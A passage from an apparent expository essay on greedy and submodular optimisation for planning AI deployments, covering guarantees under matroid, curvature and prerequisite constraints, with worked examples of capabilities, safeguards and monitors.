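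Under a matroid, the rule always achieves at least half the value of the best allowed set. Let g₁, …, gₖ be the rule's choices in order and O the best allowed set, filled up to k items if necessary. The third matroid condition lets us number the items of O so that each oᵢ was still allowed when the rule chose gᵢ. (We number them from last to first. O has one more item than the rule's first k − 1 choices, so one of its items can be added to them. We call that item oₖ, remove it from O, and repeat with the first k − 2 choices.) Since the rule chose gᵢ, adding oᵢ at that point would have gained no more than gᵢ did. By submodularity, adding oᵢ to the rule's final set G gains no more than that either. The gains from the gᵢ sum to V(G), so adding all of O to G gains at most V(G). Therefore V(O) ≤ V(G ∪ O) ≤ 2V(G).

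When the constraint takes p matroids to describe and the tools are substitutes, single steps guarantee 1/(1 + p) of the best value. The assistant that could not combine web pages with email or payments needed two matroids, so the guarantee there is a third. It rises to half if each tool has a fixed value.

A randomised method called continuous greedy restores the 63 percent guarantee under a single matroid, a result that took about 30 years to reach, as Feldman and Ward (2026) recount in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*. The method raises the weights of many items a little at a time and settles on a definite set only at the end, so it can compute a plan but is not a way to release items one after another. Feldman and Ward also prove that if submodularity fails even slightly, the ordinary greedy method may have no fixed guarantee under a matroid.

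### Curvature

The tight examples so far all contain an item that becomes worthless once others are in place. If items overlap only a little, the rule should do better, and Conforti and Cornuéjols showed in 1984 by how much. For each item x that has some value alone, compare its gain when the developer adds it last, after everything else on the list, with its gain when the developer adds it first. The curvature, κ, is the largest proportional drop:

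κ = 1 − min [V(E) − V(E − x)] / V({x}), with the minimum over all such x.

The curvature κ is 0 when values are additive. It is 1 if some item, such as *c* in the hazards example, adds nothing once all the others are in place. The guarantee is (1 − e^(−κ))/κ under a limit on the number of items and 1/(1 + κ) under a general matroid.

| Curvature κ | Limit on the number of items | General matroid |
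|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 67% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |

If every item keeps at least half its value in the most crowded deployment, the rule guarantees 79 percent of the best value under a limit on the number of items, or two thirds under a matroid constraint.

The definition of curvature uses V(E), the value of deploying everything on the list at once, which no safety team would test. Liu and colleagues describe a version that uses only sets the constraint allows, and illustrate it with agents that each complete a task with some probability. The same formula describes four monitors that independently catch an attack with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The weakest monitor adds 0.4 alone but only 0.0032 after the other three, so the ordinary curvature is 0.992. If the developer can run only two monitors, the largest fractional drop in a monitor's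 added value is 0.9, which occurs when it is added after the strongest one. This raises the guarantee from 75.2 to 77.5 percent. The rule picks the two strongest monitors, which together catch 98 percent of attacks and are the best possible pair. Curvature is high here because the monitors are good, and it puts the guarantee well below the actual result.

Rajaraman and Vaze (2018), in *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint*, add a measure, d, based on the rule's own choices. It is the smallest ratio, across all steps, of the chosen item's gain to the gain of the best alternative still available. The guarantee under a matroid becomes 1/(κ + 1/d), up to a maximum of 1. If κ is 0.5, a rule whose every choice gains at least twice as much as the runner-up finds the best plan. If κ is 1, the same margin guarantees two thirds of the best plan's value. A tie at any step that counts makes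 d equal to 1 and brings back the older bound, as happens with the monitor and the filter. The developer already measures the gains needed for d when running the rule, and can take a close decision as a sign that more planning might help.

### Benefit minus harm

These guarantees do not hold for net value. Suppose a general-purpose model *x* has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8.9. Ten specialised tools each have a benefit of 1 and do no harm, but *x* does everything they do. The net value of *x* is 1.1, which is more than the 1 from any tool, so a developer following the rule deploys *x* first. None of the tools then adds anything, and the developer ends with 1.1. The best plan is to deploy only the ten tools, for a value of 10.

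With n tools and a model with benefit n and harm n − 1.1, the rule still gets 1.1 while the best plan is worth n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the rule guarantees no fixed fraction of the best plan's value. V is still submodular here, but it is no longer monotone. The proof fails at its first step because adding the best plan to what the rule has already deployed gives a total value of 1.1, and the proof needs at least n.

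The no-added-harm test would have worked in this case, since it rejects *x* and passes all ten tools, but it would also reject the tools if they did even trivial harm.

Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity*, call an item like *x* a "bad element" and repair the greedy method so that it cannot fall into this trap. Their "distorted greedy" method assumes that B is monotone and submodular and that each item adds a fixed, non-negative amount of harm. It runs for k rounds. In round r it scores each item as

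(1 − 1/k)^(k − r) × (gain in benefit) − (added harm),

then adds the item with the highest score if that score is positive, and otherwise adds nothing in that round. With k = 10, benefit counts for only 39 percent of its real value in the first round. Its weight rises each time and reaches 100 percent in the last round, while harm counts in full throughout.

In the example, *x* scores 3.9 − 8.9 = −5 in the first round and each tool scores 0.39, so the method takes a tool. Each added tool reduces the benefit *x* would add, so *x*'s score stays negative even as the weight on benefit rises. After ten rounds the developer has all the tools and a value of 10.

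The changing weight is what makes the proof work. Write w for the weight in the current round and S for the set at its start, and consider the quantity wB − H, with the weight changing from round to round. It starts at 0 and ends as the net value of the final set. In each round it rises by the score of the chosen item, or by 0 if the method adds nothing, plus (w/k)·B(S), which comes from the increase in the weight on benefits already gained. By the averaging argument from the 1978 proof, the best score is at least (w/k)·[B(O) − B(S)] − H(O)/k. The terms with B(S) cancel, so each round contributes at least (w/k)·B(O) − H(O)/k, and the k rounds add up to

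V(final set) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · B(O) − H(O) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · B(O) − H(O).

This is weaker than a guaranteed fraction of the best net value. If the best plan has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, its net value is 9 and the method guarantees about 5.3. With a harm of 6, the best net value is 4 and the guarantee is only about 0.3. With a harm of 7, the bound is negative, so even deploying nothing would meet it. The guarantee is therefore useful when the best plan's harm is small relative to its benefit, and it disappears when harm exceeds about 63 percent of benefit. Harshaw and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more without an impractical number of evaluations.

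This result mostly excludes safeguards, since a safeguard that reduces harm would count as an item with negative harm. Harshaw and colleagues report that Sviridenko and others had already obtained a bound of the same form that covers safeguards that reduce harm by a fixed amount, but with a method too slow for practical use. Neither result covers a monitor that prevents more harm when the model it watches is more dangerous.

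Distorted greedy still proceeds in single steps, and it suggests demanding more benefit per unit of harm from early releases than from later ones. A harmful product released early can make many safer ones pointless, and this risk shrinks as fewer releases remain. But the developer has to know k at the start, because the weight in each round depends on how many rounds remain.

### Orders that may have to stop early

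A developer often doesn't know how many releases there will be. For additive values under a matroid, the greedy order still matches the best plan wherever it stops, as the last section showed. When the items are substitutes, the value is monotone and the only constraint is the number of items, the greedy order is worth at least 63 percent of the best plan at every stopping point, because the greedy rule makes the same choices however many releases there turn out to be.

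*General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2018) sets up a framework for comparing such orders, with infrastructure as the main example. A network of roads or cables takes years to build, but people want to use it before it is complete. The competitive ratio of an order is the largest value, over all k, of the value of the best k items divided by the value of the first k items in the order. A perfect order has a ratio of 1, and greedy's 63 percent guarantee corresponds to a ratio of e/(e − 1), or about 1.582.

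In some problems no order is best at every step, even for a planner with complete knowledge. Bienkowski and colleagues give a small example on a grid, whose five rows can stand for products and four columns for kinds of attack, making 20 hazards. Five safeguards each cover one row, protecting one product against all four attacks. Two others each cover one column, protecting all five products against one kind of attack. The best two safeguards are the columns, which cover 10 hazards, while any other pair covers at most 8. The best five are the rows, which cover all 20. But an order that starts with both columns covers only 16 after five steps, because each row then adds just two. Every order therefore falls to 80 percent of the best value at either two or five safeguards, a ratio of 1.25 between the best value and the order's value.

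The same work contains the first method to beat the greedy ratio for substitutes. Its ratio is 1.373, or about 73 percent of the best value at every stopping point. The method works in phases and commits to a target in each one:

1. List the value of the best set of every size.
2. Choose a target size k, larger than the last target size, for which the increase in best value since the last target, divided by k, is greatest.
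3. Add the items of the best set of that size, always taking the one with the largest marginal gain among those still missing.
4. When the whole target is in place, choose the next one.

On the grid, the best sets of one to five safeguards cover 5, 10, 12, 16 and 20 hazards. The first target can be the two columns, whose ratio of 10/2 = 5 ties with a single column for the highest. The next target is the five rows, because their ratio of (20 − 10)/5 = 2 is higher than that for a set of any other size.

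Committing to a target gives a stronger guarantee than the greedy steps in the 1978 proof. There, each step towards the best set of k items closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so five steps towards a set of ten are guaranteed to close only 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent, of the original gap. If the developer spends all five steps on items from the target set, choosing the best ones first, they close at least half. However, a long phase may look poor until it is nearly finished, which is why the method chooses its targets carefully.

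The method requires the best set of every size before it starts, and finding those sets generally takes exponentially many evaluations. Bienkowski and colleagues therefore present it mainly as a proof that good orders exist, although they suggest that it could run on approximate answers. They argue that heavy computation is reasonable when a project takes much longer to build than to plan. This argument fits a railway better than a series of AI releases, where the planner would have to learn the value of combinations by testing systems that may not exist yet.

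For a developer that can't do this, single steps still do fairly well. The greedy order guarantees 63 percent of the best plan's value, this much more demanding method guarantees 73 percent, and the grid shows that no method of choosing an order can guarantee more than 80 percent. So more than half the gap between the greedy guarantee and 100 percent comes from not knowing when the releases will stop, and better foresight about the items can't close that part of the gap.

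### Wider classes of problem

Once value is no longer submodular, the greedy order can be far worse than other orders. Suppose a developer can build any number of capabilities but may switch on only a set whose total harm is at most 10. The value of what it has built is the total benefit of the best set it could switch on. One capability has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 10. Ten others each have a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1, and there are many trivial features with a benefit of 0.01 and no harm. A developer following the greedy method builds the first capability, since it adds the most value. Building one of the ten would then gain nothing, because the developer could not switch it on alongside the first and would get less benefit by switching it on instead. Each trivial feature still adds 0.01, so the developer spends the next nine steps on those. After ten steps it has a value of 3.09,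 while building the ten capabilities with a benefit of 2 would have given 20.

Bernstein and colleagues show that the greedy ratio has no upper limit for this knapsack problem, nor for several others, such as choosing items that do not conflict or linking pairs of points by routes that do not cross. All these problems still have a weaker property called accountability, which means that every set contains an item whose removal lowers the set's value by no more than the average value per item. For problems that have this property, and in which a combined set is never worth more than its parts separately, they give a method with a ratio of 2.618, which guarantees 38 percent of the best value. It builds the best set of one item, then of 3, then of 8, then of 21, each about 2.6 times the size of the last. In the example above, it would start adding the ten middling capabilities in its second phase.

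*Incremental Maximization via Continuization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed order can guarantee a ratio below 2.246 for accountable problems, which means no fixed order can guarantee more than about 45 percent of the best value. A developer that picks its order at random can reach a ratio of 1.772 on average. The paper also shows why a property like accountability is necessary. Suppose *a* is worth 1, and *b* and *c* are worth nothing alone but M together. Any order must start with *a* to have any value after one step, but then it is worth only 1 after two steps, when M was available. If M is large, no order can guarantee a good fraction of the best value at both steps, whether or not the developer plans ahead.

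### Withdrawing an item

All these guarantees assume that whatever the developer deploys stays in place. *Robust Sequence Submodular Maximization* (Sallam, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which losing one item ruins the greedy choice. Suppose one broad safeguard is worth 1, ten narrow ones are worth 0.1 each but duplicate parts of the broad one, and minor fixes are worth 0.001 each. With a limit of ten items, the greedy method takes the broad safeguard first. The narrow ones then add nothing, so it fills the other nine places with minor fixes, for a total of 1.009. If the broad safeguard fails, only 0.009 is left. Ten narrow safeguards would have been worth 1, and 0.9 after any one of them failed.

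Sallam and colleagues suggest choosing the first item greedily and then choosing the rest as if the first did not exist. The developer would take the broad safeguard and nine narrow ones, for a value of 1, and would keep at least 0.9 after any single failure. Under the ordinary rule, those nine look wasteful because their marginal gain is zero, so a developer that judges safeguards only by what they add today will tend not to have backups.

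### When the order itself changes the value

So far, the value of a deployment has depended on which items it contains, not on their release order. But order can matter even after everything is out. *Through the Lens of Sequence Submodularity* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Piacentini, 2020) studies recommendation systems in which a user picks the first suitable film on a list. Customers may likewise stay with the first AI product that meets their needs.

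Suppose there are eight customers. Product 1 gives only one of them a benefit, of 4. Product 2 gives that customer and one other a benefit of 2 each, and product 3 gives all eight a benefit of 1 each. Released alone, the products give totals of 4, 4 and 8, so the greedy method starts with product 3. Everyone then has a product and nobody switches, so the total stays at 8. Releasing the products in the order 1, 2, 3 gives 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. Bernardini and colleagues show that with longer lists of this kind the greedy method can do arbitrarily badly.

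The 63 percent guarantee still holds for sequences under three conditions, which Liu and colleagues trace to work by Streeter and Golovin in 2008. First, adding items to the end of a sequence must never lower its total value. Second, an item's gain must never rise as the sequence before it gets longer. Third, adding items to the front of a sequence must never lower its total value. The products fail the third condition. Products 1 and 3, released in that order, are worth 4 + 7 = 11, but releasing product 2 before them lowers the total to 4 + 0 + 6 = 10.

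Bernardini and colleagues restore the 63 percent guarantee for many problems of this kind by letting the greedy method insert each new item anywhere in the sequence. In the example, it would still pick product 3 first, then insert product 1 before it and product 2 between them, and so reach 12. Insertion also gave better results on average than the original greedy method in 11,000 simulated problems in which a drone searches for a moving target, especially when the most effective searches came late. A developer can use insertion to plan its releases before making any, but once it has released product 3, it can't go back and release product 1 first.

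## The case for planning ahead: items that pay off only together

Most of the guarantees in the last section depend on items being substitutes. But a safeguard and the capability it guards are often complements. The step-by-step rule can then release nothing, as happened with the monitor and the more harmful version of its model.

### A capability and its safeguard

Suppose a capability provides 6 units of benefit. It causes 10 units of harm without its safeguard and 1 unit with it. Besides reducing that harm, the safeguard's only effect is a loss of 1 unit.

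| Deployed | B | H | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability alone | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Safeguard alone | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A developer that starts from nothing and uses the net-benefit test rejects both items, because either one alone would lower V. It stops at a value of 0, while the best plan reaches 4, so the rule does not guarantee even a small fraction of the best plan's value.

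The capability has a marginal gain of −4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. The safeguard's gains are −1 and 8. Each gain rises by 9, the harm the safeguard prevents. More careful testing would not help, because the developer has already measured every single step correctly. The distorted greedy method of Harshaw and colleagues would also select neither item, since neither would ever get a positive score.

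### Different tests for safeguards and capabilities

A developer can reach the best plan one item at a time by applying the no-added-harm test to safeguards and the net-benefit test to capabilities. The safeguard leaves H at 0, so it passes the no-added-harm test even though V falls to −1. The capability then raises V to 4, so it passes the net-benefit test.

The developer needs both tests. If it applied the no-added-harm test to everything, the capability would fail even with its safeguard in place, because H would rise from 0 to 1, and the developer would be paying for the safeguard without getting the capability. A harm ceiling of 5 would also work here, since it allows the safeguard first and then the guarded capability.

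Using two tests works well if safeguards never add harm, each costs a fixed amount, and capabilities don't affect one another. The developer ends up with every safeguard on the list, so each capability does as little harm as it can, and deploys every capability that is then worth having. The result falls short of the best plan by at most the cost of the safeguards that plan leaves out.

That loss can be large. Suppose the list also includes nine safeguards that each lower the total value by 1 and prevent nothing. The developer admits all of them and ends at 4 − 9 = −5, which is worse than deploying nothing. To avoid this, it has to ask which capability each safeguard is for and whether it will ever deploy that capability, which already requires a little planning.

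The two tests can also stop a developer from releasing items that are worth having together. A monitor that stores users' conversations might leak them, adding 0.5 to harm. It would then fail the no-added-harm test, even though the monitor and the capability together would still be worth 3.5. The same happens when two capabilities need each other. If each costs 1 to run and they have a benefit of 6 only together, both fail the net-benefit test, and neither is a safeguard that could be released under the no-added-harm test instead. Sometimes nobody can build the safeguard until the risky capability is in use.

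### What a second peak requires

Evolutionary biologists study a similar problem. A population changes mostly one mutation at a time, and natural selection favours mutations that raise fitness. Biologists describe the fitness of all possible genotypes as a landscape, in which a peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. A population can get stuck on a low peak. If we treat each deployed set as a genotype and V as its fitness, the example above has two peaks, "nothing" and "both".

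Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011) proved in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* that a second peak requires two changes that each hurt alone but help together. More exactly, both halfway states, where only one change has been made, must be worse than both the starting state and the final one. In the example, the halfway states are worth −4 and −1, and the other two are worth 0 and 4.

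Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) explain the argument in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. They consider routes from one peak to another, made of single changes. A peak is better than all its neighbours, so every route has to go down and come back up. They choose the route whose lowest point is highest, breaking ties by how few times a route visits that level. Suppose *m* is a lowest point on this route, with *u* just before it and *w* just after it. Both *u* and *w* are better than *m*. They differ from each other by two changes, so exactly one other state, *m′*, is a single change away from both. If *m′* were better than *m*, they would have chosen the route through *m′* instead. So *m* and *m′* are both worse than *u* and *w*, which makes the two changes a pair of the required kind.

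The changes can include withdrawals. In the earlier example where a general-purpose model *x* could do two tasks at once, *x* alone was worth 5 and the specialists *y* and *z* were worth 6 together. With *x* and *z* in place, V is 4. Withdrawing only *x* lowers V to 2 and adding only *y* lowers it to 3, but doing both raises it to 6. So the condition also applies to traps among substitutes.

Saona and colleagues extend the result by proving that the number of such cases is at least the number of peaks minus one. The same two items count as a new case for each combination of other items in which this happens. A developer with four peaks therefore has at least three cases, but they may involve only two pairs of items, such as two unrelated capabilities that each have their own safeguard. If there are no such cases, there is only one peak, and any series of single improvements ends at the best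 plan. To confirm this for twenty items, a developer would have to check 190 pairs, each against 262,144 combinations of the other items, or about 50 million cases. As with gross substitutes, the developer would need a structural reason to expect that there are none.

A pair of items that are harmful alone but helpful together does not always create a trap, because a third item may provide another route to the best plan. Suppose the developer also has an older product with a benefit of 5 and a harm of 3, and the same safeguard would prevent 2 of that harm. The product passes the net-benefit test with a gain of 2, then the safeguard passes with a gain of 1, and then the capability passes with a gain of 5. The capability and safeguard are still harmful alone and helpful together when nothing else is in place, but there is only one peak and the rule reaches it. Saona and colleagues mention a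 result by Crona and others that such a pair guarantees a second peak if no other pair of items can reverse the sign of each other's effects.

The theorem assumes that every item is either present or absent, that no single change leaves V the same, and that the developer can add or remove any single item. The step-by-step rule, however, never removes anything, so it can miss the best plan even when there is only one peak. Suppose *x* now does each of two tasks for a benefit of 3, with a total harm of 1, while *y* does only the first task and *z* only the second, each for a benefit of 4 and no harm. The rule adds *x* for a value of 5, then *y* for 6, then *z* for 7. *x* then adds only harm, and withdrawing it would raise the value to 8. There is no pair of the required kind, and *y* with *z* is the only peak, but a developer that can't withdraw *x* can't reach it.

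### Harms that arise only in combination

Items can also be harmless separately and harmful together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules for how they combine. A system that has all of a rule's inputs also gains its outputs. In the paper's travel-booking example, a system that can search for flights, search for hotels and look up the user's profile gains the ability to find the best price, which none of the three would provide alone.

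The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can do after the rules have been applied until they add nothing new. In the travel example, a system that starts with only the user's request and profile ends up with all twelve capabilities on the list. Spera calls some capabilities forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

The central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Its proof needs only three capabilities, *u₁*, *u₂* and a forbidden *f*, and one rule, that *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*. For example, *u₁* might let an assistant read customer records, *u₂* might let it publish web pages, and *f* would be publishing customers' private data. The sets {*u₁*} and {*u₂*} are each their own closure, so both are safe, but their union is unsafe because its closure includes *f*.

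Spera concludes that checking components separately can never guarantee the safety of a system built from them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have long studied attacks that gain access by combining permissions. Rules with several inputs seem to be common in practice, since Spera found them in 42.6 percent of the agent records examined.

This theorem is a strong objection to reviewing each item alone, but under the step-by-step rule the developer tests S + x, which is everything already in use together with the new item. A reviewer who looks at *u₁* and *u₂* separately approves both. A developer following the rule with *u₁* already in use tests *u₂* alongside it, finds *f*, and rejects *u₂*. The developer would also catch a harm that needs three capabilities, which a reviewer who tested only pairs would miss. But the developer has to test what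 the whole system can do, because installing *u₂* next to *u₁* and then trying only tasks that use *u₂* by itself is still reviewing items alone.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so a developer can build any safe set one item at a time, in any order, without passing through an unsafe one. With the guarded capability, by contrast, both routes to the best plan led through a loss. A joint harm lowers the marginal gain of whichever item comes second, as with substitutes, while a safeguard raises it.

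So joint harms give a weaker reason to plan ahead than joint benefits do. The main risk is a dead end, as in the earlier example where web browsing ruled out email and payments. Spera's model also leaves out safeguards, because it assumes that adding a capability to an unsafe set can never make it safe. With safeguards, a subset of a safe set may be unsafe, so the developer may again have to add items in a particular order.

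### Errors in Spera's greedy guarantee

The same paper gives a guarantee for adding capabilities greedily, which would support taking single steps if it were correct. Theorem 8.4 states that the size of the closure is submodular. Corollary 8.5 states that a developer who greedily adds up to k capabilities therefore gains at least 63 percent of the most it could have gained.

The three-capability example contradicts the theorem. The closures of {*u₁*}, {*u₂*} and {*u₁*, *u₂*} have sizes 1, 1 and 3, so *u₂* adds one capability to an empty system but two to a system that already has *u₁*. Under submodularity, that gain could not increase. The proof relies on the claim that closure size has diminishing returns in every finite closure system, and this example is a finite closure system in which it does not. Matroid rank functions do have diminishing returns, but the rank of a set is not the size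 of its closure.

The greedy guarantee also fails in a larger example. Suppose *u₁* and *u₂* unlock 98 other capabilities, but only together, while *d₁* and *d₂* each unlock one other capability. With a limit of two items, the greedy method takes *d₁* and then *d₂*, for a closure of 4, when *u₁* and *u₂* would have given 100. The greedy result is 4 percent of the best, and the percentage tends to zero as *u₁* and *u₂* unlock more.

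Both results do hold if every rule has a single input. The closure of a set is then the union of its members' closures, so maximising the closure's size is a coverage problem like the one with safeguards and hazards, and the greedy guarantee applies. But joint harms, the danger Spera set out to describe, can't arise in such a system, because any forbidden capability in the closure of the whole set is already in the closure of one of its items.

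Two further results in the paper fail. According to Lemma 10.1, every safe new capability supplies the last missing input of some rule. With nothing deployed, *u₁* is a safe addition, but the only rule still lacks two inputs. A developer that used the lemma to list its safe next steps would miss *u₁*. According to Theorem 9.4, deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is computationally hard. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one item would make it safe. The developer can check this by computing the closure of the set and of each set with one item missing, which takes eleven quick calculations for ten items. Listing all the minimally unsafe sets could still take a very long time, since there can be exponentially many.

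### How fast the guarantees decay

Real lists of items may be mostly substitutes with a few complements, so it matters how quickly the 63 percent guarantee weakens. The measures below assume that deploying nothing has a value of 0 and that adding an item never lowers V. They can cover benefits that items produce jointly, but not the guarded capability, whose value falls before it rises.

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio, γ. They were studying how to choose a few variables that together best predict another. Greedy methods did well at this even when the variables were highly correlated, and existing theory could not explain why. To find γ, take any set S already in place and any group T of further items. Add up the gain each item in T would have if it joined S alone, then divide by the gain from adding the whole group. The smallest value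 of this fraction is γ, so

Σ [V(S + x) − V(S)] ≥ γ · [V(S ∪ T) − V(S)] for every S and T,

with the sum over all x in T. If the items are substitutes, γ is 1. If some group is worth something together but its items gain nothing singly, γ is 0.

The greedy method guarantees at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value when the only constraint is a limit of k items. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, gives a short proof that changes one step of the 1978 argument. The gains from adding each item of the best set on its own now add up to at least γ times the shortfall from the best value, rather than the whole shortfall. The best next item therefore closes at least γ/k of the shortfall. After k steps, the remaining shortfall is at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original, which is no more than e^(−γ).

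Suppose features *a* and *b* are worth 1 each alone and 4 together, while two unrelated features, *c* and *d*, are always worth 1.01 each. Then γ is 2/4 = 0.5, which guarantees 39 percent of the best possible value. With a limit of two items, the greedy method selects *c* and *d*, which are worth 2.02, about half of the best possible 4. In the example where *u₁* and *u₂* unlocked 98 other capabilities, γ is 0.02, which guarantees 2 percent, and the greedy method got 4 percent.

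Under a matroid constraint, the decay is worse. *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any fixed γ below 1, the greedy rule's worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the size of the largest allowed set. One of the paper's constructions, which works for any such γ, can be read as a developer that has several products and must choose one version of each. The stand-alone version is worth 1 immediately. The other version is worth nothing until the developer has built some shared infrastructure, and is then worth much more. The greedy rule chooses the stand-alone version of every product, which excludes the other version, and only then builds the infrastructure. With γ at 0.5, ten products and 100 pieces of infrastructure, the rule achieves about 19 by the paper's formula, when at least 52 was available. With 100 products and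 10,000 pieces of infrastructure, it achieves less than 4 percent of the best value.

When the only constraint is a limit on the number of items, combining γ with curvature can give a better guarantee. In *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) define a generalised curvature, α, as the largest fraction of its gain that any item can lose when others join first. They prove a guarantee of (1 − e^(−αγ))/α and show that it is exact for every α and every γ above 0. If γ is 0.5 and no item ever loses more than half its gain, the guarantee rises from 39 to 44 percent. If γ is 0, the guarantee is zero whatever the curvature. Bian and colleagues also note that the developer can compensate by choosing more items. With γ at 0.5, twice as many greedy choices guarantee at least 63 percent of the value of the best set of the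 original size.

Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, take a different approach and split V into a submodular part and a supermodular part. The submodular part has the curvature κ from the last section. For the supermodular part, they define a second curvature, λ, which is the largest fraction of an item's final gain that is missing when the item comes first. The guarantee under a limit on the number of items is

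(1 − e^(−(1 − λ)κ))/κ.

If κ is 1 and some item starts with only a quarter of the complementary gain it would have at the end, λ is 0.75 and the guarantee is 22 percent. Bai and Bilmes also prove that at that λ, no method that uses a practical number of evaluations can guarantee more than about 25 percent. So in the worst case, a more elaborate method can do little better than single steps unless it has some other source of information.

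They also tried a less short-sighted method. It replaces the complementary part with a simple additive estimate, chooses a set greedily, then improves the estimate and chooses again. This method has the same guarantee, and it usually did better than the ordinary greedy method in their experiments, which chose 10 items out of 20.

Computing κ and λ takes at most 2n + 1 evaluations each for n items. But the developer must already know how to split V into a non-decreasing submodular part and a non-decreasing supermodular part, and some value functions have no such split. In Bai and Bilmes's example, the first item adds nothing, the second and third add 1 each, and further items add nothing. A product would behave like this if it needed two components to work at all and had everything useful after three. The gain rises and then falls back to zero, which cannot happen when V has such a split.

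The measures can also give different guarantees for the same problem. Suppose all items but one have a fixed value of 1, and the last is worth nothing alone but adds a tiny amount for each of the others in place. The second curvature is then 1, so the guarantee from Bai and Bilmes is zero. But γ is almost 1 because the complementary gains are tiny, so the guarantee from Das and Kempe is still close to 63 percent. Another measure, the supermodular degree, counts how many other items can raise an item's gain, whatever the size of the increase.

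### A valuable set that testing cannot find

Measuring γ before relying on single steps would be useful, but Bai and Bilmes show that no practical number of tests can do this in general. Suppose every set is worth the number of items in it, except for one set containing exactly half the items, which is worth 1 less. This exception lowers γ from 1 to at most 0.5, because the item that completes the exceptional set adds nothing on its own, but that item and one more together add 2. Every test gives the same result with or without the exception unless the developer happens to test the exceptional set.

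A similar argument, which Bai and Bilmes credit to a 2016 post on a computer science question site, shows that for some problems no method of planning by trial works. Suppose the developer may deploy ten of 40 items. Every set of up to ten items is worth 0, except one set of ten that is worth 0.5. Larger sets, which the developer may test but not deploy, are worth the number of items beyond ten. The items are complements throughout, since an item's marginal gain never falls as the set grows.

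Testing other sets does not help the developer find the valuable one, because smaller sets are all worth 0 and the value of a larger set depends only on its size. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose ten items from 40. At one test a minute, trying them all would take about 1,600 years, and a million tests would have only a 0.12 percent chance of finding the valuable set. As with the earlier limit on evaluations, more computing power would not help.

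The step-by-step rule does badly here, but so does a planner who can only test combinations. To do better, the planner needs to know something about why the items work together. If the planner knew that the 40 items formed 20 matched pairs, such as a capability and its safeguard, and that the valuable set consisted of five complete pairs, only 15,504 candidates would remain.

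## The case for planning ahead: prerequisites

Items often work together because one needs another. For example, an agent that makes payments needs accurate account records, and a monitor needs access to the logs it reads. A list of prerequisites is much shorter than a table of values for every possible set of items, and it can be enough to find the best plan exactly.

### A safe order always exists

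A prerequisite order specifies which items must come before others, and no chain of prerequisites can lead from an item back to itself. A set is permitted if it contains the prerequisites of every item in it. For example, if each capability needs certain safeguards, the permitted sets are those that include the safeguards for every capability they contain.

A developer can reach any permitted set by releasing one item at a time, with the released items forming a permitted set at every step. Because prerequisites are never circular, every non-empty permitted set has an item that no other item in the set needs, and removing that item leaves a permitted set. Repeating this until the set is empty, then reversing the order of removal, gives a safe order of release.

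The union of two permitted sets is also permitted, because each item's prerequisites are in the set it came from. An antimatroid is a family of sets that includes the empty set and the union of any two of its sets, and in which every non-empty set has an item whose removal leaves another set in the family. Antimatroids can also describe alternative prerequisites, such as when a capability needs either of two monitors.

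Items in a matroid can exclude one another but have no prerequisites, while items in an antimatroid can have prerequisites but never exclude one another. So whatever a developer has already deployed under a prerequisite order, it can still add everything in any permitted set it later wants. Streit and Garg (2026) note in *Approximation Algorithms for Matroidal Prerequisite Systems* that the problem is trivial if no item has negative value, because the developer can deploy everything in a suitable order. The problem becomes difficult when some items have negative value or when the developer can deploy only a limited number, because it then has to choose which items to build towards.

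### A foundation that pays only with two products

Suppose a secure environment for running AI agents, *f*, has a value of −5 because it is expensive. Two agents, *a* and *b*, require it and add 4 each.

| Deployed | V |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| *f* | −5 |
| *f* and *a* | −1 |
| *f* and *b* | −1 |
| *f*, *a* and *b* | 3 |

A developer using the net-benefit test stops at a net benefit of 0. With the guarded capability in the last section, it could have found the best plan by testing pairs, but here no pair has a positive net benefit either. There is no limit to how many items it might need to test together. If *f* alone lowers the net benefit by 4m − 3 and unlocks m agents worth 4 each, then *f* with all but one of them is worth −1, while *f* with all of them is worth 3.

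A developer who admits *f* under the no-added-harm test would also admit harmless foundations whose products will never earn back the cost, which is the same drawback the test had for safeguards.

### Picard's closure method

Picard published a method in 1976 that finds the best permitted set exactly when there is no limit on the number of items. Mathematicians call a permitted set a closure, which is a different use of the word from Spera's. The method assumes that each item has a fixed value once its prerequisites are in place. It turns the problem into one about water pipes:

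1. Run a pipe from a source to each item with a positive value, with a capacity equal to that value.
2. Run a pipe from each item with a negative value to a drain, with a capacity equal to its cost.
3. Run a pipe of unlimited capacity from each item to each of its prerequisites.
4. Find the cheapest way to separate the source from the drain, where cutting a pipe costs its capacity. Deploy the items on the source's side.

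For any choice of items to deploy, the developer must cut every pipe that leads from the source's side to the drain's side. These include the source's pipes to the positive items it leaves out, and the pipes to the drain from the negative items it deploys. If a deployed item lacks a prerequisite, they also include a pipe of unlimited capacity, so the cut with the smallest total capacity always includes every prerequisite among the deployed items. The total capacity of any cut without an unlimited pipe is the sum of all positive values minus V, so the smallest cut gives the highest V.

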